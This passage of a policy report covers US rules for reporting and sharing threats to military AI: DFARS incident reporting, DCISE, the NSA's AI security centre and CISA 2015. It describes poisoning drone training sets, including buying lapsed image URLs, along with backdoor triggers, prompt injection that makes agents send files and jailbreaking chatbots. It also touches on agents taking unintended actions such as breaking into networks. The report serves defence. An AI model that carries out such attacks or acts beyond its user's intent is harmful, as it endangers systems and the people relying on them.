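The Department of Defense added mandatory reporting to that regulation in October 2015. Analysts at DC3's DoD-DIB Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE) receive incident reports and send out warnings. Pentagon officials may also share a report's contents with organisations whose work the attack could affect, anyone who can help diagnose it, counterintelligence and police investigators, and companies in the voluntary programme. They are not required to, so a contractor that files a report cannot assume that others at risk will hear of it.

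Before releasing anything, officials must remove as much information identifying the contractor as they can. The eCFR text defines this information broadly, including details that identify a company only in combination, such as a programme description and a factory location. For an ordinary intrusion, analysts can remove all of this and still share something useful, because a malicious address works as a warning without any mention of the victim.

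A warning about a recognition model is harder to anonymize, because the technical details that make it useful could also identify the company. The regulation lets officials release identifying details if the purpose of the release requires it, so they would have to decide case by case how much of the contractor's anonymity to give up.

### The voluntary programme

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program dates from 2008, according to Executive Gov. The Pentagon's chief information officer is responsible for it, and DCISE runs it day to day. For most of its history, the programme admitted only contractors with a security clearance. A final rule from the Department of Defense (2024) opened it to every contractor that owns or operates an unclassified system holding covered defence information. The change matters for AI because a start-up that labels images or writes navigation software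 may handle such information for years without getting a clearance.

To join the voluntary exchange, a company signs a standard agreement with the government and lists its contacts and their citizenship. If it wants to receive classified warnings electronically, it also needs a facility clearance at Secret level or above, approved storage and access to the Pentagon's secure communications.

In its invitation to new members, DC3 offers threat intelligence, direct work with government experts, and incident reporting and analysis at any hour. Its more specialised services include analysing the traffic at a member's firewall and scoring the threats in it, having vetted outside researchers look for flaws in the member's public-facing systems, and providing a dashboard of current threats. These services could well help a company that builds AI, for instance by catching an intruder who is copying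 a model's weights out of the network. They are much less likely to reveal that somebody has changed labels in a training set, since a few edited labels produce no suspicious traffic.

DC3 says more than 1,200 companies belong to the programme. US agencies usually estimate that the defence industrial base has more than 100,000 companies, so roughly one in a hundred is a member, though the members probably include most of the large contractors. Host (2026), in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*, reports that up to 95% of the threat data is unique compared with commercial sources. The actual share could be much lower, and a unique warning may not be useful to the company that receives it. A count of the intrusions that members stopped because of a warning would be better evidence of the programme's value.

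Under the eCFR rules, members may use government information only on systems in the United States and share it only inside their own company, with US citizens who need it. They may not give it to another company, even to someone there with a clearance, unless the government agrees in writing. They may not build it into a product.

These limits can make it harder for warnings about AI to reach the people who need them. Suppose DCISE warns a drone maker that attackers have tampered with a software library used to train image models. The drone maker might not use the library itself, but its model supplier does. Unless the supplier is also a member, the drone maker must ask permission before forwarding the warning. Even within one company, the engineer who knows the model best may be a foreign national, who would need an exemption to see the warning.

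Contractors face fewer restrictions when they share information with the government. Officials encourage them to send in anything that could help others, including suspicious activity they are not required to report. Membership is not supposed to help or hurt a company when it bids for contracts, and either side can end the arrangement at any time.

### The industry's own centres

Contractors can also share information with each other without going through the Pentagon. The National Defense ISAC (ND-ISAC) serves defence companies, and the Aviation ISAC, founded in 2014, serves airlines, airports and aircraft manufacturers. A company that builds both airliners and military aircraft has reason to join both, because the same intruder may target both businesses.

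These centres let companies exchange information outside government control. A member of the Pentagon's programme cannot share government warnings with its ISAC without permission, but it can share whatever its own staff discover. A federal law protects companies from lawsuits for sharing such information, but that protection was due to expire on 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

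ND-ISAC also hosts CyberAssist, a website that explains the Pentagon's security rules to suppliers who cannot afford a compliance department. One of its pages, ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, notes that the reporting clause goes into all contracts except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, which the military buys in the same form as any other customer. An air force could therefore buy a ready-made recognition model under a contract that does not oblige the seller to report an attack on it. If the seller also supplies civil drone companies, a warning might reach them through the Aviation ISAC, but only if someone chose to send one.

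### An example: tampered images in a drone's training set

Suppose a company of forty people labels aerial photographs for a firm that writes a drone's recognition software as a subcontractor to the drone's maker. At 10 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer at the labelling company notices that several hundred pictures of tanks, all with the same sticker on them, are labelled "truck". The server's records show that three weeks earlier somebody logged in over the internet with a stolen password and changed the labels.

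The Air Force supplied the photographs for this contract and restricts who may have them, so they are covered defence information. Because somebody altered them through a network without permission, the company must report the incident.

| When | What the labelling company must do | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| From Monday, 10 a.m. | Find out which servers, accounts and files the intruder reached | Its own staff |
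| By Thursday, 10 a.m. | Report on DIBNet and tell the drone's maker | Pentagon analysts, main contractor |
| As soon as practicable | Pass the report's number to the drone's maker or to the software firm | Whichever of the two it chooses |
| When it isolates a malicious program | Send the program to DC3 | DC3 analysts |
| For 90 days after the report | Keep disk copies and recordings of network traffic | Investigators, if they ask |

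The software firm needs the news most urgently, because it may be training a model on those pictures that afternoon. But under the federal regulation, the labelling company must send its full report to the Pentagon and the drone's maker, while the software firm might get only a reference number, or nothing. In practice somebody would probably telephone the firm, and a well-written subcontract would require that call.

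The Pentagon then decides what to do next. DCISE could send the programme's members the address the intruder logged in from and a description of the method, without naming the victim. Investigators could open a counterintelligence case. Other companies that train on the same photographs would hear of the tampering only if the government or one of the contractors decided to tell them.

The labelling company must examine its own network, but even in this clear case the clause does not require anyone to trace which models were trained on the altered pictures during the three weeks, or which drones now carry those models. The 90-day rule covers disks and network traffic but not earlier versions of the data set, which an engineer would need in order to see exactly what had changed. A mislabelled photograph does not run, so it is not malicious software as the clause defines it. If the intruder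 left no program behind, the company has nothing that it must send to DC3, although investigators could ask for the pictures.

If nobody had broken in, and the tampered pictures had come from a public collection that the company downloaded and merged with the Air Force's photographs, it would be doubtful whether the company had to report them. The public pictures are not restricted information. A cautious lawyer would say the duty still applies, because whoever planted the tampered pictures used the internet to do so, and the pictures could harm the restricted data set they are now part of. Another lawyer could reply that nothing happened to the company's network. The company could avoid the argument by reporting voluntarily, which the regulation encourages.

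The server's records might instead have expired, leaving the engineer with several hundred wrong labels and no idea whether an attacker or a tired colleague caused them. The 72 hours run from the discovery of an incident, but the clause does not define discovery. Liezenga and colleagues found that poisoning is hard to diagnose even in a laboratory, so a company could in good faith spend weeks investigating before it believed that the 72 hours had begun.

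Attacks on a finished model can fall outside the reporting rules. If an enemy paints a pattern on a truck's roof and a drone fails to recognise the truck, no contractor has a cyber incident to report, because the enemy has not used a computer network.

### What the 2026 defence act changes

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and has two sections on the security of military AI.

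Section 1512 gave the Pentagon itself 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address threats such as malicious code hidden in saved model files, model tampering, prompt injection, model theft and supply-chain attacks. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by 31 August on its current practices, the gaps in them and any further powers it needed.

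Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then require contractors to follow it, by amending the DFARS or in some similar way. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft and procedures for reporting incidents. Congress defined the covered AI to include a model's weights and source code, the software used to evaluate it, and the data used to develop it.

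That definition would remove much of the doubt in the labelling company's case. Tampered pictures would be a security matter because the model learned from them, even if they were public and nobody had broken into a network. But the section applies to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon, and the labelling company's agreement is with the software firm. Unless the Pentagon requires contractors to pass the new terms down to their subcontractors, as it does with the 72-hour clause, the terms could fail to cover the company that found the tampering. Congress also left the Pentagon to decide what counts as an AI incident and how quickly a contractor must report one.

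The law firm Crowell & Moring called the section "an important first" in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The firm expects the framework to enter both the DFARS and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking that contractors protect their networks. Building on CMMC would save contractors from learning a second system, but CMMC's requirements come from a standard for keeping restricted information confidential. A company can control every login and still train a model on poisoned images it downloaded itself, so the framework would need new checks on where data came from and who edited it.

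Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress update to Congress, also 16 June 2026, but none for the framework or the contract terms. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August commentary in the Washington Examiner, described the report required by section 1512 as still owed and due in about three weeks. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since delivered the report or published the policy. The reporting clause is still dated May 2024, so a contractor that finds tampered data has to use the old definitions.

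### What Congress proposed for 2027

A House subcommittee wanted to go further and give AI its own reporting system. Section 1501 of its May 2026 draft (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*) would make one official responsible for collecting reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities from across the Pentagon. The official would sort the reports by whether they need a department-wide, programme-level or local response. In the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before continuing to use the affected AI system in operations.

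The draft's definitions fit AI much better than those in the 72-hour clause. An incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, leaving its approved limits or becoming markedly worse at its mission in realistic conditions. Near misses would also count. The company would not have to show that an attacker had used a network, or even that there was an attacker, so the drone that missed the truck with the painted roof could qualify. The tampered photographs could count as a vulnerability, since the term covers exploitable weaknesses in an AI system "or related component". The company could report them before any aircraft flew with the resulting model.

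The draft would also protect contractors and subcontractors at any level that report in good faith. The Pentagon could not take action against their contracts on the basis of the report alone. This may matter more than any deadline to a small company whose income depends on one customer. The word "alone" leaves a gap, though, because a customer that learns from a report that a supplier was careless can usually find another reason to drop it.

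The draft is less clear about who would have to report. It would make the Pentagon require "prompt" reports, but it doesn't specify a number of hours, and it describes contractors as allowed to report rather than required to. The law firm Wiley wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that details remained vague apart from the protected disclosures.

MeriTalk reported in June that the full House committee had approved a bill containing the programme. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. Provisions often change or disappear in negotiation, so contractors should not plan around the May wording. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does contain a trial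 of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. Such tools typically find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can access it. One might have shown the labelling company that an old account could still edit its training labels.

Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand have proposed a separate bill for the largest AI suppliers, those with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. They would also have to describe who has access to the weights and to training, and certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon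 was still correct.

The seven-day rule sensibly allows for slow diagnosis, because the seven days would start when a company understood how serious a flaw was. A company could still take its time reaching that conclusion. The bill fits the big developers of general-purpose models, several of which signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. Many of the smaller companies that supply data or recognition software for a drone would fall below the threshold.

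### Cost and duplicate reports

Contractors have long complained that security rules cost too much and make them report the same event several times. The clause supports the second complaint, since a report on DIBNet does not release a contractor from any other duty to report. New AI rules could add to the duplication. If both 2027 proposals became law in their original form, a large AI supplier whose model weights were stolen from a covered system might have to report the theft under the existing clause and again under the Banks and Gillibrand bill, and the Pentagon's new AI official would also expect to be told.

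In the federal regulation, the Pentagon justifies compulsory reporting by calling cyber threats to contractors' networks an "unacceptable risk" to its information. DCISE's services are free to members, and a contractor that pays an outside firm to run its security may let that firm file the report. But contractors still have to pay for investigating an incident, preserving disks and making any repairs. Members of the voluntary programme also act on government warnings at their own expense.

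These costs burden small companies most. Under the clause, the forty-person labelling company has the same 72 hours to report as an aircraft maker with its own security centre. A small company is also less likely to have kept records showing who changed a label, so it may pay for an investigation and learn very little.

Congress has partly sided with the contractors. Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, a law firm's summary of the fiscal 2026 bill, describes a push for the Pentagon to harmonise its cybersecurity rules for contractors and cut duplicate requirements. Section 1513 goes further for AI by requiring the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of new security requirements against any slowdown in AI development before imposing them. For example, a duty to keep a signed history of every training set would be cheap for a company that starts now and expensive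 for one with ten years of unlabelled archives. Under that test, the Pentagon could reasonably require it for new data only.

Some of the duplication is inside the Pentagon. According to The Record, the House wanted a review of overlapping cyber responsibilities, while the Senate's draft would merge two senior cyber posts, including chief information officer, into a new undersecretary post. The chief information officer's staff are responsible for the voluntary programme, so either proposal could affect who runs it. Contractors would probably benefit more from a single form that every office accepted than from a reorganisation. The form would need three questions that the present rules do not require: which model was trained on the affected data, which version is in service, and who else uses the same data.

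## The NSA's AI security centre: turning intelligence into published practice

Contractors report attacks to the Pentagon after they happen. The NSA tries to help before an attack by publishing advice that draws on what it learns from spying on foreign governments. In 2023 it opened a centre to do this for AI.

### Why a spy agency gives security advice

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's most sensitive computers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the NSA director's role as National Manager for national security systems. US law defines these as systems that hold classified information or are critical to military or intelligence work, including equipment built into weapons. The recognition software on a combat drone would normally qualify.

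Spying can help with defence, because an agency that reads a foreign hacking unit's messages may learn which weaknesses the unit is studying before it attacks anyone. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 (Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). According to Breaking Defense, an NSA study had found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit vulnerabilities in American and allied AI. Nakasone wanted one place for "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" and writing guidance on good practice.

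The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, which gives it a reason to keep some flaws secret. If a foreign army used the same recognition model as an American contractor, keeping a weakness in the model secret could help the NSA attack the army's systems but would leave the contractor's exposed. The NSA has not publicly explained how the centre would handle such a case.

Nakasone placed the centre inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's unit for working with companies, because he saw AI security as mainly a cybersecurity job. By 20 October 2026, when it announced guidance on AI incidents, the NSA (2026) was calling the centre the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA has tasked it with detecting and countering AI vulnerabilities, building partnerships with industry and experts, and developing, evaluating and promoting good practice. The centre serves the owners of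 national security systems and the defence industrial base.

The centre may soon move. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the agency was replacing its directorates with five new bodies, including one for cybersecurity and one for AI, and that the fate of the Collaboration Center was unclear. A former official expected the new bodies to be fully working by January 2027.

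### From a secret to a recommendation

The NSA does not reveal how it arrived at any particular recommendation, so outsiders have to infer the process from its descriptions of its work and its publications.

Suppose analysts intercept messages in which a foreign unit discusses buying lapsed web addresses that once hosted pictures for a popular image collection. The unit plans to put altered pictures there for drone makers to download. To protect the source, the analysts remove the dates and the names of the unit and the collection, leaving only a general method of attack.

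They can then look for a public source that describes the same method. Researchers demonstrated this attack in 2023, and the NSA's May 2025 guidance describes it and cites their work. Because the guidance cites a public source, foreign readers and others outside the agency cannot tell whether it also drew on secret intelligence.

The companies and allied agencies come next. Companies know whether a remedy would work in a real development team, and allies may have intelligence of their own. The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NSA issued with British, American and other partners in November 2023, list Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors. The May 2025 guidance names only government agencies as authors, so readers can't tell whether companies helped.

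The agencies then publish the same text. The NSA released the 2025 guidance on 22 May, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) put it on its own website a day later, so a small Australian satellite company could get the advice from an agency it already knew.

The NSA can often be much more specific about ordinary break-ins than it was in the 2025 guidance on AI data, which names no attacker or malicious file. In October the NSA (2026) joined the FBI in an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government, and tagged its announcement with the group's name, Flax Typhoon, and the names of particular files. Defenders can search their networks for those files the same day.

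### The May 2025 guidance, applied to sensor data

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance on training data, lists ten practices and examines three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. None of its examples involves an aircraft or a satellite, so readers have to partly infer how it applies to their sensors.

The data supply chain is the route by which data reaches a model. Many public image collections are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed address can replace the picture. The agencies report that buying enough addresses to poison a collection often costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. They advise the people who compile a collection to attach a hash, or digital fingerprint, to each item, and developers to discard any download that does not match its hash. A company that trains a drone's detector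 on public pictures before refining it on military ones could make this check immediately if the collection came with hashes.

Several organisations may handle a military recording, even though such recordings rarely come from the open web. An aircraft records infrared video, a base copies it, one company labels it and another trains a model on it. The agencies recommend that somebody digitally sign the original and that anyone who changes it sign the new version. The data should be stored in a database that, where feasible, allows additions but no changes. If the database fails its certificate check, the developer should abort the training and look for tampering. A satellite company that crops its images permanently would have to store every cropped version as a new entry, which could become expensive.

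These records would have helped the labelling company whose tank pictures an intruder marked as trucks. Its engineer could have seen which account signed the new labels and recovered the old ones. But an intruder who stole the signing key along with the password could have signed the false labels too.

Developers who build on another organisation's model should ask its maker to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. The word "known" makes this a weak assurance, because a maker that never checked the data could honestly give it.

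The agencies suggest two defences against maliciously modified data. One is to remove statistical outliers before training, and the other is to combine several different models so that the rest outweigh a poisoned one. Both are harder with military sensors. A picture of a rare missile launcher in odd light is also an outlier, so a filter might delete an image the air force needs. A ground server can run several models, but a small satellite may lack the power to do so.

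The agencies also advise adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. This now looks doubtful for language models, because Souly and colleagues later found that a larger data set offers little protection. A developer building a model to summarise satellite reports would do better to check where each document came from than to collect more documents.

Data drift occurs when the data a model receives gradually stops resembling its training data, as when a satellite camera ages or a drone trained on summer landscapes flies in winter. The agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. The rule suits aircraft less well than an ageing camera, because a squadron that moves from desert to snow changes the images its model receives overnight, while a patient attacker could poison each round of retraining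 only slightly.

The squadron's engineers could learn more by regularly running the model on a fixed, signed set of test images. A lower score would suggest that the model or its software had changed, while an unchanged score would suggest that the surroundings had changed. The test would still miss a model that fails only when a particular sticker is in view.

One of the ten practices could make sharing harder. The agencies say an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If a model misreads a secret satellite image, the record of its mistake would also be secret, and the company that built the model may have no one cleared to read it.

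### What has followed

The NSA had already published advice in April 2024 for organisations that run AI built by others. In the release, carried by CSIAC, NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber called the agency "uniquely positioned" to combine security guidance, AI expertise and threat analysis. The agency has joined in at least three more publications since the data guidance.

The December 2025 guidance covered AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as the motors that steer a ground station's antennas. The spring 2026 guidance covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. CISA (2026) lists Canada among the partners this time, along with Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* lists five types of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour,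 structure, and accountability. A satellite operator would face a privilege risk, for example, if an agent that only needs to read a satellite's telemetry also had permission to send it commands.

The October 2026 guidance shifts the focus from attacks on AI to harm that AI agents cause themselves. In it, the NSA offers ten practices to help organisations recognise, contain and report "control incidents", especially during testing. In these incidents, an agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend, such as breaking into another system. A contractor testing an agent that plans drone missions would find the guidance useful.

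### Free services for contractors

Any company that has a Pentagon contract or access to non-public Pentagon information can use the Collaboration Center's security services free of charge. The NSA offers four:

| Service | What it does | Possible use to a company building AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protective domain name service | Blocks connections to known malicious addresses | May stop tampered software from sending stolen passwords to its maker |
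| Attack surface management | Finds weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet | May find a training server that someone left open |
| Threat intelligence collaboration | Shares NSA threat intelligence | May reveal that a foreign service is interested in a certain technology |
| Continuous autonomous penetration testing | Runs automated mock attacks on internal networks | May show that an intruder could reach the model's weights |

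All four protect the network around a model. None of them checks its training data.

The NSA does not say on its services page how many companies have enrolled. MeriTalk reported that Morgan Adamski, then head of the Collaboration Center, put the defence industrial base at more than 300,000 companies. That is about three times the usual official estimate. Adamski said the NSA could not talk to all of them on any given day and that not all would use what it shared. Readers would learn little about AI from a count of enrolled companies unless the NSA also counted how many of them build or train models.

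### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

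These deals create a new information-sharing problem. If a model gives a dangerous answer on a secret network, the Pentagon sees the failure, but the company has the knowledge to diagnose it. The company, in turn, may be the first to hear when a researcher finds a flaw in the public version of the same model. The Pentagon did not explain in its announcement how the two would alert each other.

In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the full contracts and for any differences between the companies' terms. Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful information on safeguards against misuse. It is unclear whether she has received the contracts.

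OpenAI has published more than the Pentagon. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its account of their February agreement, the company says it runs its own safety checks on the model and can independently verify that the military stays within agreed limits. It also promises engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. They are probably the most useful channel for reporting flaws because they could examine a failure on a secret network, although they could not describe it freely to uncleared colleagues. The Pentagon planned a working group with AI developers and cloud providers. OpenAI expected the group to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security, but did not mention a procedure for urgent flaws.

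The February agreement covers use in the cloud and excludes devices in the field, so OpenAI's model could help analysts on the ground study satellite reports but could not run aboard a drone. The agreement also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, unless they sign a new one. Without one, the NSA, which runs the AI security centre, would not discover the model's failures by using this service itself.

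The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify AI the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies will have to tell the government about important changes, including many security fixes. The rule protects a squadron from losing its software in wartime, but waiting for approval could delay an urgent fix. A company could also report a change without explaining the flaw behind it.

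The same directive requires the NSA, through its AI centre, and several other departments to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partnerships may involve sharing threat intelligence, staging joint mock attacks on AI and helping companies vet staff. Their stated purpose is to secure America's most advanced AI, including against rivals who train imitations on its answers. The mock attacks could also expose weaknesses that matter to the military.

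A dispute between the government and a company can make it harder for them to share information. Anthropic was missing from the May list because the administration had tried to ban its products from government work, even though its Claude model was already running on classified networks. The directive requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows temporary exceptions for reasons that include threat intelligence sharing, so agencies can still receive warnings from those companies.

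### Is the advice too general, and does anyone answer?

An engineer who builds aircraft detectors could reasonably find the published guidance too general. It advises looking for anomalies but gives no threshold for identifying them in an infrared image, and it doesn't identify which sensors foreign services are studying. Some of this is unavoidable in a document that anyone may read and forward, but that openness also allows a forty-person subcontractor to use it without a clearance.

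The NSA could give cleared engineers a second version with the missing details. The June directive is a step towards this because it asks the NSA and intelligence officials for standard methods of testing AI "at appropriate classification levels". The methods were due in the autumn, and it is unclear whether they are finished.

The NSA's failure to measure the effect of its guidance is harder to excuse. It publishes guidance regularly but gives no figures for how many contractors follow it or whether those who do suffer fewer attacks. It could ask a sample of contractors what they have changed. With a contractor's consent, it could also add harmless altered images to a training set, before and after the contractor adopts the guidance, and check whether anyone notices them.

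The complaint that sharing runs only one way has had support inside the NSA. Adamski used the phrase "a black hole" for partnerships in which officials send out information without context, or companies send it in to little effect. She wanted a conversation in which both sides contribute what they know. Because the NSA cannot have that conversation with every contractor, it works with the largest cybersecurity companies, shares protective information with partner companies and helps write security standards.

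This can work well for ordinary attacks, since a large security company can block a malicious address for all its customers at once. The KA-SAT attack also supports Adamski's account, because the NSA could help within hours through its existing relationship with Viasat. No comparable case involving an attack on an AI model is public. The people who know most about a poisoned training set may work at a small labelling company that has had no contact with the NSA. The agency also takes part in Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, but those flaws don't include mislabelled photographs. If the labelling company files the report its contract requires, the report goes to the Pentagon's cyber crime centre, and the NSA's AI specialists will hear of it only if somebody there passes it on.

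## The US law that protects companies that share threat information

The forty-person labelling company could write to other firms that train on the same photographs, or give the intruder's address to an ISAC, without waiting for the Pentagon to pass on its warning. Its lawyer would probably first want to know whether anyone could sue the company for sharing this information.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share threat information with the government or with one another. It is usually called CISA 2015, so people confuse it with the cyber agency CISA, which Congress created three years later. The Act first expired in September 2025. Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time, most recently until 11 December 2026.

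### What a company may share

The Act protects two kinds of information. The first is a "cyber threat indicator", which means information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as malicious reconnaissance, a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, a way of tricking legitimate users into letting an attacker in, or the harm an incident caused. It also covers any other attribute of a threat that no law forbids the company to disclose. This definition is much broader than the technical traces that engineers call indicators, so an incident report or a description of an attacker's methods can also qualify.

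The second kind is a "defensive measure", such as a technique or piece of software that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Examples include a rule that blocks a malicious address and probably a filter that finds tampered training images. Congress excluded measures that break into or substantially harm other people's systems without their consent, so the Act does not authorize a company to hack its attacker.

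Both terms depend on what counts as a "cybersecurity threat". Congress defined it as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. A "security vulnerability" is any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

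In 2022 Congress removed these definitions from the Act's own section of the US Code, according to the amendment notes reproduced by Counsel Stack. They are now in section 650 of the same title (PolicyRisk, *§1501 Definitions*, 2026). The Act's expiry date does not apply to that section, so if the Act lapsed, the definitions would remain in law but the protections that rely on them would end.

### The protections and their conditions

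If a company shares or receives an indicator as the Act requires, a court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against it for doing so. To keep this protection when sharing with the federal government, the company normally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's email address, web form or automated feed. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) quotes the agency's legal role as a "Federal civilian interface" for such exchanges. A contractor that sends an indicator directly to the Pentagon or the NSA gets some of the Act's other protections but generally not this one. The President may open more channels, but Congress barred putting one in the Pentagon.

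Competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators or helping each other deal with a threat. General Atomics and Anduril could therefore share information about an intruder who had broken into both companies' networks, so long as they did not also discuss prices. This matters in military aviation because the companies with the most useful information often bid against each other.

Information that a company gives the federal government under the Act is exempt from public-records requests. Giving it does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, which keeps a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court. This protection for privilege covers only disclosure to the government, so if a company sends its lawyers' analysis of a break-in to an ISAC, an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand it too.

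Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows is personal and that is not directly related to the threat. It can use software to do this. Aerial photographs of tanks would rarely contain personal information, but a report on a prompt injection might contain an analyst's whole conversation with a language model, including colleagues' names.

The government may use the threat information a company shares for cybersecurity, to prevent death or serious harm, to protect children, and to investigate certain crimes, such as espionage, fraud and theft of trade secrets. Officials may not use it to regulate or punish the company's lawful activities, although they may use it to inform new security rules. A military buyer that dropped a supplier because of a report could still argue that it was protecting its own systems, which is a permitted purpose.

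In 2015, privacy campaigners feared that the Act would become a surveillance law. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) says the government would be unlikely to meet all of the Act's conditions if it broadly collected information crossing private networks. The paper acknowledges that a sensor may have a legitimate security purpose, such as helping a company protect its network.

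The Act does not override contracts or classification rules. If the labelling company's subcontract forbids it to discuss the drone's training data with outsiders, the company still needs its customer's permission to warn them.

### How well the definitions fit AI

Congress wrote the law's definitions with attacks on computer networks in mind and did not mention AI. The conclusions below are interpretations of the text, not court rulings.

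| Case | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses a stolen password to relabel training images | Clearly | The intruder defeated a login and corrupted stored data |
| A thief copies a model's weights from a server | Clearly | The list includes descriptions of stolen information |
| An attacker plants altered pictures in a public collection | Doubtful | Nobody broke into the developer's system |
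| Hidden text makes an AI agent send restricted files to a stranger | Clearly | The text is a method of defeating a security control |
| A user talks a chatbot out of its safety rules | Doubtful | The rules may protect the public, not the computer system |
| A hidden trigger in a model's weights lets an impostor log in | Clearly | The trigger helps someone defeat a security control |
| A detector misses vehicles with patterned roofs | Doubtful | The weakness gives nobody access to a system |
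| A model breaks into another company's network by itself | Clearly for the victim, less so for the developer | The developer's account may go beyond describing the break-in |

The public collection raises the same doubt here as under the 72-hour reporting clause. The attacker used the internet to plant the pictures, but the developer chose to download them, perhaps from a web address that the attacker had lawfully bought. It also matters what the company wants to share. Sharing the fingerprints of a few hundred bad pictures would be easy to defend as "necessary" to identify a threat, but sending the entire collection for others to inspect would be harder to justify.

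Whether the Act covers a prompt depends on what the prompt achieves. The Act's item on tricking "a user with legitimate access" raises the question of whether an AI agent is a user, but a lawyer could avoid it by relying on the broader item about defeating security controls. The broader item helps less if a prompt only makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, because the person who wrote it may have reached no restricted information and broken only the terms of service. A rooftop sign that diverts a drone is a doubtful case for another reason, because the sign is a physical object, although the drone's computer did process the instruction.

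The law is hardest to apply to flaws in the weights of an aircraft's AI model. Weights are arguably software, so a hidden trigger that opens a ground station's login fits the definition of a vulnerability well. But an enemy who uses a printed pattern to hide a truck from a drone has not gained access to the drone, read its files or defeated a control that protects its computer. A company could argue that the enemy damaged the integrity of the drone's information, since the detector now reports an empty road. The argument is reasonable, but a cautious company may not want to be the first to try it in court.

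When a model breaks into a network without anyone telling it to, the victim can share the address and method as it would for a human intruder, because the definition of a threat begins with "an action" and does not require a person to take it. The model's developer would have a weaker case for protection if it shared training records that might explain why the model behaved as it did. It could argue that the records fall under the last item on the list, which covers other attributes of a threat. Even then, the Act would protect the developer only from being sued for sharing the information, and the victim could still sue it over the break-in.

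Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership organisation for companies that share threat intelligence, says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He would still like Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, which steal a model by using its answers to train an imitation. The attacker may be a paying customer who asks ordinary questions, so it is hard to say which question began the unauthorised effort. The case for coverage would be stronger if the customer used thousands of false accounts to get round a limit.

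If a company's warning falls outside the Act's definitions, the Act does not protect the company, though sharing the warning is not in itself illegal. The company has to decide whether a warning that mostly benefits others is worth the legal risk.

### Lapses and short extensions

Congress set the original Act to expire after ten years. The table shows what has happened since. Its lapse dates come from CISA's guidance, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

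| Period | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
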